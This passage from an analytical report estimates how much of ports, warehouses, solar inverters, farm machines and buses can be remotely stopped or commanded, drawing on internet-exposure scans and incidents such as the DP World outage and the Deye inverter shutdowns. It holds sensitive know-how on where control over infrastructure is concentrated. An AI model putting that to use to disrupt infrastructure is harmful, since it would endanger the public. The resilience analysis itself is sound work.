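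Yard cranes need much less attention. The terminal operating system, software that tracks every container and assigns every move, sends the crane a job, such as fetching a container from the third layer of a certain row. The crane then moves into position, picks up the container and puts it down by itself, all inside a fenced area, as the crane maker Konecranes (2023) describes.

A person takes over to load the container onto a lorry, because the driver may be standing nearby and lorries stop in slightly different places. Konecranes' *Remote Operating Station (ROS)* says that human operators must do this part for safety reasons. Typically, the crane holds the container above the lorry and a request appears in the control room. The next free operator uses the crane's cameras to lower the container, then hands control back to the software.

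Konecranes says that one operator can handle up to five yard cranes in a shift. ABB, which makes crane control systems, puts the number at around 25. Both companies want to sell automation, but both figures could be right, because the number depends on how often each crane needs an operator. Suppose loading a lorry takes 90 seconds of an operator's time. A crane that serves eight lorries an hour then needs 12 minutes of that time, so one operator can cover five cranes at most. An operator with 25 cranes can give each only 2.4 minutes an hour, which is enough if the cranes mostly serve driverless vehicles and need an operator only when something goes wrong.

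ABB says quay cranes usually have one operator each, because so much of the work still needs manual intervention. The port economists Notteboom, Pallis and Rodrigue write that one operator can control several cranes. ABB's account is more convincing, since the company would benefit from claiming more cranes per operator.

An operator in an office also depends on what the crane's sensors can detect. Port companies told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that rain or fog can stop automated and remote cranes when a driver in the cab might still be able to see, though GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) attributes this view to only a few of the people it interviewed. If fog means 25 cranes need help at once, their one operator has the same problem Waymo's assistants had during the San Francisco power cut.

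The sensors can also override the operator. On a crane that loads trains at Altenwerder, 30 scanners continually compare the space around it with how that space should look. If they detect an unknown object, the crane stops, according to HHLA's *Human machine interaction*.

### What share of terminals is automated?

Port researchers distinguish three levels of automation. In a semi-automated terminal, usually only the yard cranes are automated. A fully automated terminal also has driverless vehicles between the quay and the yard. A "completely automated" terminal also has remotely controlled or automated quay cranes, but it still needs workers to secure containers and mechanics.

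Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* counts 76 terminals with some form of automation, or 9.0% of the world's roughly 850 main container terminals. Fifty of the 76 are semi-automated. The count is probably incomplete. According to China's State Council, China alone had 30 automated container terminals in 2025, and another 30 automated terminals for other cargo.

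The share of capacity that is automated is harder to establish. Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) summarises the International Transport Forum's estimate that 53 terminals were automated to some degree, representing around 4% of world capacity. That looks too low, because 53 is also 4% of the world's roughly 1,300 container terminals of all sizes, and automated terminals are larger than average. The 4% may be a share of terminals rather than of capacity.

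Land area is a better guide. The 2025 inventory gives automated terminals 14.7% of the total, although its own averages imply slightly less:

automated terminals: 76 × 74.7 hectares = 5,677 hectares

all main terminals: 850 × 51.7 hectares = 43,945 hectares

share of area = 13%

If automated terminals handle about as many containers per hectare as the others, they have roughly 13–15% of the capacity of the main terminals and a slightly smaller share of world capacity. Control room staff could stop most of the work at these terminals, because a terminal with no working yard cranes soon has nowhere to put containers. They could also redirect containers within the yard. Starting work on a ship with nobody on the quay is close to impossible, because workers have to attach and remove the container lashings by hand.

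GAO compared the ten largest US container ports with ten large foreign ones in June 2023.

| Equipment | US ports that have it | Foreign ports that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated gates | 10 | 10 |
| Automated or remotely operated yard cranes | 4 | 9 |
| Driverless vehicles that carry containers | 1 | 7 |
| Driverless or remotely operated straddle carriers, which carry and stack containers | 1 | 0 |
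| Remotely operated quay cranes | 0 | 6 |

These counts exaggerate how common the equipment is, because GAO counted a port if even one of its terminals had it. Long Beach has five terminals, and only two of them used four or more of the ten technologies GAO looked at. GAO also chose the foreign ports from the 21 busiest in the world, which are the ones most likely to have enough cargo to pay for automation. One person it interviewed thought a terminal needed at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU a year to have a chance of recovering the cost. (A TEU is the capacity of one twenty-foot container, so a forty-foot container counts as two.)

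Gates are the most widely automated part of a terminal. Cameras and radio tags identify the lorry and its container, and at many terminals a clerk then checks the details from an office. At one terminal described by GAO, clerks used to deal face to face with nearly 5,000 lorries a day. Gates need far less machinery than cranes, but a terminal can't deliver anything by road unless they open.

### Robots carry the shelves, people pick the goods

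A driver takes the container to the warehouse, since driverless lorries are still rare on public roads. The cartons inside are often stacked loose from floor to roof, and people unload most of them by hand. Some warehouses now unload them with robot arms on wheels.

Storage is much easier to automate. In some warehouses, cranes run along tall racks and put away whole pallets. In others, low wheeled robots drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker. A screen shows the worker which item to pick, and the robot takes the shelves away afterward. The worker no longer has to walk miles of aisles but still handles every item.

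Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had a million robots in more than 300 buildings, apparently the largest fleet of any company. It also employs about 1.5 million people. Its shelf-carrying robots aren't among the world's 5 million industrial robots, because the International Federation of Robotics counts mobile robots separately. They mostly work in areas closed to staff, but a newer model, Proteus, can drive among people.

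Picking is difficult for robots because a warehouse may hold millions of different products, including soft, fragile and slippery ones. In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot arm with a sense of touch, and said it could handle about 75% of the types of items the company stores. If a customer orders three items and each has an independent 75% chance of being one the robot can handle, the robot can pick the whole order only 42% of the time, and a person would have to pick at least one item in the other 58% of cases.

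No official statistic gives the share of warehouses with automated storage or mobile robots. The delivery company DHL estimated in 2016 that 80% of warehouses were manual, 15% had equipment such as conveyors and 5% were automated. The market research company Interact Analysis later forecast that about a quarter would have some automation by 2027. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a warehouse with conveyors could count as automated in one and not in the other.

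Both also count warehouses rather than goods. Suppose a quarter of warehouses are automated and each handles three times as much as a manual one:

share of goods = (0.25 × 3) / (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1) = 50%

Some of that equipment has no network connection, and in some buildings people could keep working without the equipment. A reasonable guess is that commands to machinery, mostly sent from inside the building, could stop 15–35% of the world's warehouse work. Hardly any warehouse could restart and keep shipping goods without people there, because someone has to unload, pick, pack and clear jams.

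### When the schedule disappears

Software can stop or redirect far more of this work than you would expect from the machine counts. Staff in a warehouse with no robots may get instructions through headsets or handheld scanners on which aisle to go to and what to collect. These instructions don't count as remote operation, but staff often wouldn't know what to do without them.

Containers look much the same from outside, and a yard may hold tens of thousands of them in stacks up to five or six high. If a terminal loses its records, staff have to search for each container by its number. In stacks of five, the average container has two others on top of it, so a crane working without a plan would make about three lifts to retrieve one. Many online retailers' warehouses depend even more on their records, because workers put each item wherever there is space and only the database records where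 it is.

Changing a record can redirect goods without sending a command to any machine. If someone changes a container's destination in the terminal's software, drivers doing their jobs correctly may put it on a different ship. The ship must still have room, customs may need to release the container, and a lorry driver who came for one container will probably notice if the crane delivers another.

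Disconnecting a port terminal from the internet can stop deliveries even when its cranes still work. DP World, which handled about 40% of Australia's container trade, took its computer systems offline on 10 November 2023 after finding an intruder in them. Its terminals in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Fremantle could still take containers off ships, but lorries couldn't get in to collect them, so deliveries by road stopped for about three days.

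When the gates reopened on 13 November, about 30,000 containers were waiting. DP World expected to move about 5,000 out that day. At that rate, the backlog alone would take six days to clear, and the company announced on 20 November that it had finished. Dockworkers were taking industrial action at the time, which probably slowed the work. As with Jaguar Land Rover, the effect was indirect, because nobody reported that attackers had sent commands to the machinery.

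Stopping a supply chain is much easier than running one. Restoring the software let the terminals reopen, but drivers, crane operators and lashers still had to move all 30,000 containers.

Automated terminals still depend on labour. HHLA says Altenwerder was the world's most automated container terminal when it opened in 2002. Yet Strong (2026) reports in *Hamburg terminal disruptions hit throughput* that the company's Hamburg terminals together handled 7.7% fewer containers in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. The causes included strikes, bad weather, changes in trade and the introduction of more automation. HHLA hasn't said how much each contributed, but its chief executive said the company needed to stabilise its automated processes.

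People also make decisions that the software isn't designed to make. The head of HHLA's automation subsidiary gives the example of a ship running late. Staff may decide to leave 50 containers behind so that it can sail on time, or send them to the next port by lorry.

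## What do counts of equipment exposed to the internet measure?

Most of the sector estimates so far rely on surveys, trade counts or guesses. Security companies can count industrial devices worldwide without surveying owners, by recording which devices respond on the public internet. Their recent totals range from under 200 to nearly 20 million, and none measures the share of the physical economy that can be operated remotely.

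### What a scan counts

A scanning company sends a harmless request to each address on the public internet, using an industrial protocol, a standard language in which controllers and control rooms exchange messages. The company records anything that replies in the same protocol. Some replies include the maker and model, but many don't. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) found that only about a fifth of the devices using Modbus, the most common protocol in its count, identified themselves.

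A host is an internet address that responds to a scan. One host can run several services, such as an industrial protocol and a web page, and it may be a modem that connects other equipment to the internet. Companies therefore get different totals depending on whether they count hosts, services or devices. Censys, an American company that scans the whole internet, counted services in *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) and hosts in *2026 State of the Internet* (2026). Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026) reports the largest total.

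| Source | Period | What it counted | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | 2025 | Devices on 15 protocols | 68,243 |
| Censys | Early 2026 | Hosts | About 134,000 |
| Censys | 2024 | Services | Over 145,000 |
| Bitsight | 2025 | Addresses per month on 15 protocols | About 180,000 |
| Palo Alto Networks | 2024 | "Devices and services" | Nearly 20 million |

Censys (2026) puts the number of hosts in 2024 at about 129,000, so exposure measured in hosts rose by 4%. Comparing the two Censys figures directly would wrongly suggest a fall of 8%, because they use different units.

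Palo Alto Networks' figures are even easier to misread. For 2024, the company counted 19.6 million devices and services on 1.77 million addresses, or about 11 per address, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet*. Ordinary web services made up the largest share. For 2023, Palo Alto Networks and Siemens' *OT Security Insights 2024* (2025) reported 1.25 million exposed "devices". That was almost certainly a count of addresses, because the 2024 address total was 41.6% higher than the year before, which implies 1.25 million addresses in 2023. Comparing the two headline figures would therefore show a sixteenfold rise that didn't happen. The company also describes an increase from 6 million to 20 million as a "332 percent surge", but the rise is about 230%.

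### Protocols, building controls and decoys

The choice of protocols affects the count as much as the choice of unit does. Kopriva (2024), in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, found that three scanning services counted 61,700, 111,100 and 237,200 devices in the same month. The largest count, from Censys, fell to 106,200 when Kopriva limited it to devices using common industrial protocols.

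Scanners also disagree when they look for the same protocol. For Modbus alone, Kopriva's three services found between about 6,300 and 54,770 devices. A 2026 scan described in Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* found only 179 likely Modbus devices worldwide. Its researcher filtered out decoys strictly, but the scan had received only 311 replies before filtering, so it must have missed most of what the others found.

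Many exposed devices control heating, lighting and lifts in buildings. Censys' *Research Report* counted more than 40,000 exposed devices in the United States in 2024, but only 18,000 after excluding those that use protocols found mainly in buildings. Building controls do physical work, but an office block's heating isn't part of manufacturing, mining or any of the other sectors in the economy-wide estimate. Bitsight's count also includes fuel gauges at petrol stations and software that reports on backup batteries.

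Other hosts are decoys, or honeypots, which imitate industrial equipment so that researchers can study attackers. Scanners recognise well-known decoy designs but can mistake a good imitation for a real device. Censys had labelled 307 (0.3%) of the 106,200 devices in Kopriva's narrower count as decoys. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) looked more closely at about 150,000 apparent devices on 17 protocols, and SecurityWeek reports that up to a quarter of them were decoys.

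### One maker's controllers, counted by three companies

In the summer of 2026, after attacks on Minnesota water utilities, several companies counted the controllers made by the American manufacturer Rockwell Automation that were exposed to the internet. The figures come from Censys' *Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLC Exposure* (2026), Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026), Forescout (2026), and Cheek's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (2026), published by the security company Flare.

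| Count | Date in 2026 | Hosts in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 7 April | 3,891 |
| Censys | 30 July | 2,945 |
| Forescout | 3 August | 2,844 |
| Cheek, before exclusions | July to August | 1,610 |
| Cheek, without likely decoys | July to August | 1,512 |
| Cheek, everything seen over a month | July to August | 2,810 |

Forescout and Cheek used the same search engine but identified Rockwell equipment differently, and Forescout's total was 77% higher than Cheek's 1,610. Cheek thinks the gap with Censys's count is probably due to differences in coverage and in how each search engine interprets a device's reply.

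Cheek's monthly total is much higher than the single collection because many of the devices are online only some of the time. Devices that changed address would be counted more than once, but only 28 of the 2,623 identifiable devices appeared at more than one address. An owner who checks once and finds nothing exposed may have checked while the device was offline.

One site can also account for many hosts. In a sample of 434, Cheek found 285 groups of neighbouring addresses, and the largest group had 19 hosts that looked identical. Applying the same ratio to Censys's July figure gives:

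2,945 hosts × 285/434 = about 1,900 sites

The sample wasn't random, and unrelated customers of one mobile carrier can have neighbouring addresses, so 1,900 is only a rough estimate. It also isn't a count of controllers, because about a third of the hosts worldwide in Censys's data were cellular modems, which pass messages to equipment behind them.

Forty-two of the hosts in Cheek's data shared one made-up serial number and ran on rented cloud servers, so they were clearly decoys. The data also missed some real controllers. Cheek searched separately for older Rockwell models that use a different protocol and found 41 hosts, 34 of which were not in the main data.

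These differences make short-term changes hard to interpret. Censys's US figure fell by 24% between April and July. Owners may have disconnected their controllers, more controllers may have been offline on the day of the July count, or the scanner's coverage may have changed.

### Why exposure is a poor measure of remote operation

Most equipment that takes remote commands probably doesn't appear in these counts, because grid companies, railways and mines usually send commands over private networks or encrypted connections that don't respond to outside scans. A scan could find none of Rio Tinto's driverless trucks even if operators in Perth can direct them.

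A scan can miss equipment that takes commands over the internet. A home solar inverter, for example, typically opens the connection to its manufacturer's server itself and receives commands over that connection, so it doesn't need to answer requests from anyone else. South Australia's shutdown drill in August 2026 was to cover about 100,000 household solar systems, three-quarters as many as the hosts in Censys's worldwide total, but few of those systems are likely to be in that total.

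Scans also miss some unprotected remote control. Nawrocki, Schmidt and Wählisch (2019), in *Uncovering Vulnerable Industrial Control Systems from the Internet Core*, analysed six months of traffic at a European internet exchange, where separate networks pass data to one another. They found unprotected industrial systems that recent scans had missed. A firewall can block a scanner's request while the owner's commands still cross the internet unencrypted.

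A company can also reduce its exposure without giving up any remote control. *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* (2025) describes how Censys found nearly 400 control screens for American water facilities on the public internet in October 2024. Censys reported them to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which worked with the software's maker and the utilities to protect them. More than 300 had been open to anyone, at least for viewing, and by May 2025 fewer than 20 still were. Many operators can presumably still use the same screens remotely after logging in. If so, exposure fell by more than 90% while the remotely operable share hardly changed.

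The counts also include equipment that can't control anything. Rodda and Mavroudis included a protocol for marine navigation equipment such as GPS receivers, and Comparitech's 179 devices included electricity meters and data loggers. Of the water facilities' screens, 95 required a login, 264 let anyone view but not change settings, and 40 let anyone take control. But these categories are based on what a stranger could do, and a screen that was read-only to the public might have given full control to an operator with a password.

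A count also doesn't show how large a process each device controls. A controller might run a town's pumps or one fan, and its reply to a scan may look the same either way. Censys warns that a device responding over Modbus could be a hobby project, and describes an impressive control screen full of valves and pumps that turned out to belong to a brewery.

Since nobody knows the total number of industrial devices, Bitsight divided each country's count of exposed devices by the energy its industry uses. Lithuania, which had an unremarkable count, then ranked far above every other country, while the United States and China fell towards the bottom. This is a reasonable way to compare how careful countries are, but it can't show which country operates more of its industry remotely, because a country whose companies all used private networks would score zero.

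Counts of exposed devices can't provide any of the three fractions used to calculate the remotely operable share, because an exposed device may have no actuator or may ignore commands.

### How much is unprotected, and the trend

The counts are more useful as a measure of how much industrial equipment owners have left reachable from the public internet than of how much can be operated remotely. Even the higher counts of devices using industrial protocols are in the low hundreds of thousands worldwide, and they include building controls and decoys.

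About 70% of the exposed hosts Censys counts are on consumer and mobile networks, a share that has been stable for two and a half years. Large plants usually have business connections, so much of the exposed equipment is probably at small, scattered sites such as pump houses and wells, where a cellular modem may be the only practical link. Researchers often can't warn the owner, because the address is registered to the phone company.

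Worldwide exposure rose at the start of the decade and has changed little since. Using data from two scanning services, Kopriva found about 30,000 more devices in April 2024 than in May 2021. In one service's data, most of the rise came soon after May 2021, and the total then stayed at around 100,000. Hackread's *Global Exposure of 180,000 ICS/OT Devices Raises Safety Concerns* reports that Bitsight's monthly count, which covers 13 protocols, rose from about 160,000 to 180,000 during 2024, and that Bitsight warned it could pass 200,000 within a year. The count instead peaked in January 2025 and stayed near 170,000 for the rest of the year.

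The 4% rise in Censys's count since 2024 is small enough to be a measurement error. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in July that the company's total for early 2026 was 138,000 hosts. Censys then removed hosts that were probably not real industrial devices, which cut the total to 134,000 and the rise from about 9,000 hosts to 5,000.

In the longest consistent series for a single maker, Forescout's count of exposed Rockwell controllers worldwide fell 47%, from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026. The count was back up to 4,407 by 3 August, but a change of that size could easily come from devices going online and offline. By coincidence, Forescout's *Better Safe Than Sorry* also reports a 47% fall for all exposed industrial devices in the United States between 2017 and 2024.

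Other regions have offset some of the American decline. Between 2024 and early 2026, Asia's share of Censys's total rose from 22% to 25%, while Europe's fell from 36.5% to 32%.

Remote operation may still be growing even when exposure is not. Rodda and Mavroudis cite a survey by the security company Fortinet in which the share of businesses with remote access to their operational technology rose from 40% in 2022 to 54% in 2024. Over roughly the same period, Kopriva's data showed little change in worldwide exposure. The survey may include access that only allows monitoring, but the most likely explanation is that companies put most of their new connections behind some form of protection.

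## How many separate organisations hold the remote controls?

When a company moves its remote connections behind a login, internet scans no longer detect them, but whoever holds the login can still operate the equipment. The number of separate holders matters as well as the share of equipment they can operate. Suppose operators can stop 60% of a sector remotely. If ten thousand unconnected control rooms each control an equal part of that 60%, no single intruder, mistake or order can stop much of the sector. If five companies' servers each control an equal part instead, an intruder, mistake or order at any one company can stop 12% of the sector.

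If each organisation has an independent 1% chance each year of a failure that stops everything it commands, an average of 0.6% of the sector stops each year, whether there are ten thousand control rooms or five servers. With ten thousand control rooms, about a hundred fail every year at different times, and most customers hardly notice. With five servers, nothing happens in about 95 years out of 100, but in nearly all the others one server fails and 12% of the sector stops at once.

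### Measuring concentration

Two numbers describe concentration: the capacity that the largest organisation can control remotely, and the smallest number of organisations that together control half of the remotely operable total. If a sector has 1,000 MW of equipment and operators can stop 600 MW of it remotely, the second number is the fewest organisations that together control at least 300 MW.

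| Who can command the 600 MW | Largest holder | Holders needed for half |
|---|---|---|
| 60 owners with 10 MW each | 10 MW | 30 |
| Three owners with 180, 90 and 60 MW, and 27 with 10 MW each | 180 MW | 3 |
| The same 30 owners, plus a manufacturer that can command the 27 small owners' equipment | 270 MW | 2 |

The remotely operable share is 60% in every row. In the last row, the largest holder of remote controls is a manufacturer that owns none of the equipment but has kept a connection to what it sold. A count of owners would leave it out.

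Several organisations can often command the same machine. A rooftop solar inverter may take orders from its manufacturer, its installer and an aggregator (a company that pools many small systems and trades their combined output). Adding up the machines each one can control would count the inverter three times. Their control may also be unequal, because installers and aggregators often connect through the manufacturer's servers, and the manufacturer decides how much access they get.

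An organisation that can command equipment remotely is not always needed to run it. The turbine maker Nordex cut its connections to wind farms in March 2022 after an attack on its office computers, and the turbines kept running because other companies operated them.

### Who can reach Europe's solar inverters

Solar power looks decentralised because the panels are on millions of separate roofs. The most detailed count of the organisations that can control them remotely is *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for SolarPower Europe, the European solar industry's trade association.

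Data on how much of each maker's equipment is installed aren't readily available, so DNV used the research company Wood Mackenzie's figures for shipments to Europe from 2015 to 2023. It assumed that each maker could reach 70% of its inverters, by direct command or software update. The table applies that assumption to the twelve largest makers.

| Maker | Shipped to Europe (GW) | 70% of shipments (GW) | Running share of all shipments |
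|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 114 | 80 | 32% |
| Sungrow | 54 | 38 | 48% |
| SMA | 30 | 21 | 56% |
| SolarEdge | 25 | 18 | 64% |
| GoodWe | 17 | 12 | 68% |
| Fronius | 17 | 12 | 73% |
| Growatt | 13 | 9 | 77% |
| SofarSolar | 11 | 8 | 80% |
| Ginlong | 10 | 7 | 83% |
| Fimer | 10 | 7 | 86% |
| Power Electronics | 9 | 6 | 88% |
| Ingeteam | 8 | 6 | 91% |

Three makers account for more than half of the total. DNV writes that seven makers could each manipulate more than 10 GW and that 13 could each manipulate more than 5 GW, but the counts from its own shipment figures are six and 12.

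DNV also simulated what would happen to the grid if somebody manipulated a lot of solar capacity at once, and concluded that targeting 3 GW could have significant effects. Grid operators in continental Europe keep roughly 3 GW of fast reserve for sudden losses, so a larger loss would exceed what they plan for. DNV withheld the detailed results as too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't check how serious the effects would be.

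Losing more than 3 GW of generation wouldn't necessarily cause a blackout. DNV describes the grid as quite resilient to sudden losses. When two French nuclear plants tripped together in 2023, Europe lost 2.66 GW, and the grid's frequency fell only from 50 hertz to about 49.88, well above the level at which customers start to lose power automatically. DNV was more worried about sudden changes in voltage, which could cause other equipment to disconnect.

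On DNV's assumption, 13 makers could each reach more than 3 GW. The number could be lower, because DNV also says that makers usually have no direct access to plants above 1 MW once they are running, although they still supply the software updates. About 35% of European solar capacity is in utility-scale plants. If makers could reach 70% of the rest and none of the large plants, they would reach about 46% of the total. DNV thinks more than 90% of small systems are online, which would raise that share to about 59%.

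Shipments also overstate how much capacity is in use. Makers shipped about 350 GW of inverters in those nine years, but DNV puts Europe's total solar capacity in 2024 at only 337 GW, including panels from before 2015. Unless the two figures cover different countries, some of the inverters must have been in warehouses or replaced older ones.

The amount of solar power an inverter maker can remove from the grid also depends on how much its inverters are producing at the time, as well as their capacity, so none could remove 3 GW at night. The speed of the shutdown matters too. Some manufacturers' systems in Australia took hours to respond to a shutdown command, and a loss spread over hours gives operators time to start other power stations.

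These objections could put several of the smaller makers below the threshold, but probably not Huawei. If only a tenth of the inverters it shipped shut down on command while running at half power, the grid would still lose 5.7 GW.

Counting companies separately may also understate concentration. Eight of the brands DNV names are Chinese, and together they account for about 64% of the shipments. If the Chinese government could compel all eight to act together, which is one of the threats DNV considers, a single organisation would control that entire share.

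Different brands can also share software. *60 Hurts per Second*, by the security company Bitdefender, estimates that 195 GW of solar capacity, or about 20% of the world's solar output, is connected to platforms run by Solarman and Deye. Some of those systems may only send data, so this is an upper limit on what the two companies could control.

### How the solar industry responded

The solar industry paid for the study, and the board of its trade association, SolarPower Europe, adopted it. The European Inverter Forum contributed technical advice. SolarPower Europe then asked the EU for a security standard for solar equipment and for limits on control from outside the bloc. At the launch, a director of the German inverter maker SMA called inverters the "heart and brain of the power plant", according to PV Tech's *European solar cybersecurity needs superior implementation, says SolarPower Europe*.

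European makers would gain from restrictions on their Chinese rivals, but the study also puts two of them, SMA and the Austrian company Fronius, well above 3 GW on DNV's assumptions. According to the study, the larger makers have improved their security and generally keep their data in the EU or other places with strong legal protection.

Keeping the servers in Europe affects which governments can give orders to the people running them. By itself, it doesn't reduce the number of inverters that one company can reach.

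### The Deye inverters

In November 2024 some solar inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message telling their owners to contact the dealer. They were made by Deye, a Chinese company that also supplies hardware and software for the American brand Sol-Ark.

Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that it had not controlled the inverters remotely. It said that each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised, and that a failed check had triggered the message automatically. Deye's contracts forbid distributors from selling models without American safety certification in the United States. Sol-Ark said that the inverters were Deye-branded units sold without authorisation and that it did not control Deye's actions, but it offered the owners a possible solution.

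A competitor, EG4 Electronics (2024), called the shutdowns unauthorised and pointed out that the messages mentioned exclusivity agreements. That suggests a commercial motive as well as a safety one, though EG4 stood to gain customers from the affair.

How many inverters were affected, and in which countries, is still disputed. Deye said only "a few" had displayed the message, all in the United States. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports a wider shutdown and dates it to 15 November.

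Deye's explanation also leaves open whether this was remote operation. If an inverter needs permission from Deye's server to run, the company can stop it by changing the server's response, which amounts to a remote command. If the inverter relies only on rules already in its memory, nobody sent a command that day. In both cases, one manufacturer's decision stopped other people's equipment.

### The farm machines from Melitopol

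In 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Fylyppov and Lister reported in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the soldiers couldn't start the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely.

The account comes from a single unnamed contact, who didn't say how many of the 27 machines were locked. DW reported that the Swedish maker Väderstad said publicly that machines had been remotely locked, which gives the account some support. The contact also said the thieves had found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock, but it isn't clear whether they succeeded.

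Reports disagree about who sent the command. *Farm Equipment* names the dealer, Agrotek, while *Entrepreneur* names Deere. This matters for measuring concentration because a dealer with eight branches might be able to lock only the machines it sells, whereas the manufacturer might be able to lock every suitable machine it has ever connected.

The experts quoted in *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) disagree about how far remote control of farm machines could extend. John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, thinks an attacker would have to go through one of the big manufacturers and even then work farm by farm. The writer Cory Doctorow thinks Deere's security is poor enough for moderately skilled hackers to use the same tool. The Melitopol case doesn't settle this, because locking a few machines from one dealership doesn't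 show that anyone could lock thousands at once.

### The Oslo buses

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how the company, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. Ruter found that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could update software and diagnose faults on its new bus through a mobile connection. The connection also gave Yutong access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus, a three-year-old model from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, couldn't receive updates remotely.

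Ruter didn't report that anyone had stopped the bus this way, or that Yutong had ever tried to. Yutong replied that it installs updates only after the customer agrees, and that outside signals don't affect the accelerator, steering or brakes, according to Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*. Both companies could be right, because a bus with no power can't move even if nobody has touched its brakes. The German trade magazine also criticised Ruter for comparing the Yutong with an older VDL instead of a modern European bus with an online connection. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as specific to Chinese buses, but it doesn't change what Ruter found on the Yutong.

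The two sides also disagree about how easily an owner can end remote access. Yutong said that customers could remove the SIM card and drive normally. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, reply that the Ruter test never demonstrated this, and that the project, to which Tjomsland belongs, would examine it in autumn 2026. They add that modern vehicles have other wireless links, and that diesel buses run on software too.

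About 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses (22%) come from China, according to Tu.no's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. Nearly all of these appear to be Yutongs, so if Yutong could disable all of its buses at once, Oslo would lose about a fifth of its fleet. Solberg (2026), in *Regjeringen vurderer maksgrense for kinesiske busser*, reports that by 2033, without new measures, about 60% of Norway's buses could come from countries with which it has no security cooperation.

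Yutong made just over 600 of England's roughly 30,000 buses, or 2%, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). These are about 12% of the country's electric buses. The transport secretary wrote that mechanics install their software updates in a workshop. If Yutong has no other connection to the buses, it can remotely operate none of them. But Yutong still writes the software, so an operator that installs an update without checking it has to trust the company as much as if Yutong had installed it remotely.

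### Why variety limits what one organisation can command

American water supply is far less concentrated than the inverter market. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and it would take several hundred of the largest to supply half the population. England has merged its utilities much further, and about four companies supply half its people. Two countries could therefore have the same remotely operable share of water supply but very different concentrations of control.

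Separate ownership gives some protection, and differences in equipment add to it. Suppose one company bought 500 small American water utilities and wanted to run all their pumps from a single control room. The utilities would have controllers from several makers, and different contractors would have programmed them over several decades. A message that starts a pump at one site might change a chemical dose at another and do nothing at a third. If an engineer needed two weeks to work out what each site's equipment did, the job would take one person about 20 years. For a million inverters of the same model, an engineer would need to do this work only once.

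Market share is a better measure of how much equipment a maker could operate for some products than for others. An inverter or a bus leaves the factory already programmed, so the same command should have the same effect on every unit of that model. But an industrial controller does nothing useful until somebody programs it for a particular site, so two utilities can own identical controllers that have no useful command in common. A maker's share of the controller market therefore greatly overstates how much equipment it could operate.

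Small factories vary even more. A workshop might have a new lathe that its maker can reach over the internet, an offline press from another company, and a thirty-year-old oven controlled by a dial. Most of the European Union's roughly two million manufacturing firms have fewer than ten employees. In many of these workshops, no single supplier could run everything, although one might be able to stop production by disabling a machine the rest depend on.

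Suppliers can also link businesses that look independent. One contractor may maintain the control systems of dozens of towns and keep a login to each. In 2024, Censys found the control screens of nearly 400 American water facilities on the internet. The facilities had different owners but used the same software. Counting each owner as a separate control room would give a total in the hundreds, which would be too high if the software company or a contractor could get into many of the systems.

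Variety makes it laborious, but not impossible, to command many sites. AI systems that can read control programs and technical drawings could do much of the engineer's work faster, which would weaken this protection. But they would still depend on accurate records. At an old waterworks, the drawings may show a valve that a crew removed years ago, and the only way to discover the error may be to send somebody to look.

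## How much still depends on people on site?

Besides checking old drawings, people have to visit remotely run equipment to replace clogged filters, dead batteries and worn bearings, which can't be done over the network. The value of remote control therefore depends partly on how long equipment keeps working unattended, and on whether the people who reach it can run it without the network.

### How long machines run between visits

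The mean time between hands-on interventions is the total hours a group of machines runs, divided by the number of times somebody has to go and work on one. A machine that runs 8,000 hours in a year and needs 16 visits averages 500 hours between visits, or about three weeks.

Three weeks is a long time for one machine but not for a fleet. If 100 machines each need a visit every 500 hours, the fleet needs one every 5 hours:

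500 hours / 100 machines = 5 hours

If each visit takes three hours including the drive, that makes about 100 hours of work a week, enough for two or three full-time technicians. A small crew can therefore look after many machines, but the machines won't last long without the crew. Suppose faults occur at random and each one stops a machine until somebody comes:

share still running after t hours = e^(−t/500)

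After a week, 71% of the machines would still be running, falling to 24% after 30 days and about 1% after three months. If the 100 machines formed a single production line with no room for parts to queue, the line would stop after 5 hours on average.

Few owners publish the actual intervals between site visits. Offshore wind has some of the better data, because every visit needs a boat or helicopter. In 2016, engineers at the University of Strathclyde reported that about 350 offshore turbines in Europe had averaged roughly 8.3 unscheduled repairs each per year. Adding one routine service a year gives a visit about every 940 hours, or 39 days. Three-quarters of the repairs were minor, and some of the turbines presumably kept turning until the crew arrived, so an abandoned wind farm would probably lose output more slowly than the formula implies. Operators also clear many stops by restarting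 the turbine from a control room, and these restarts don't count as visits.

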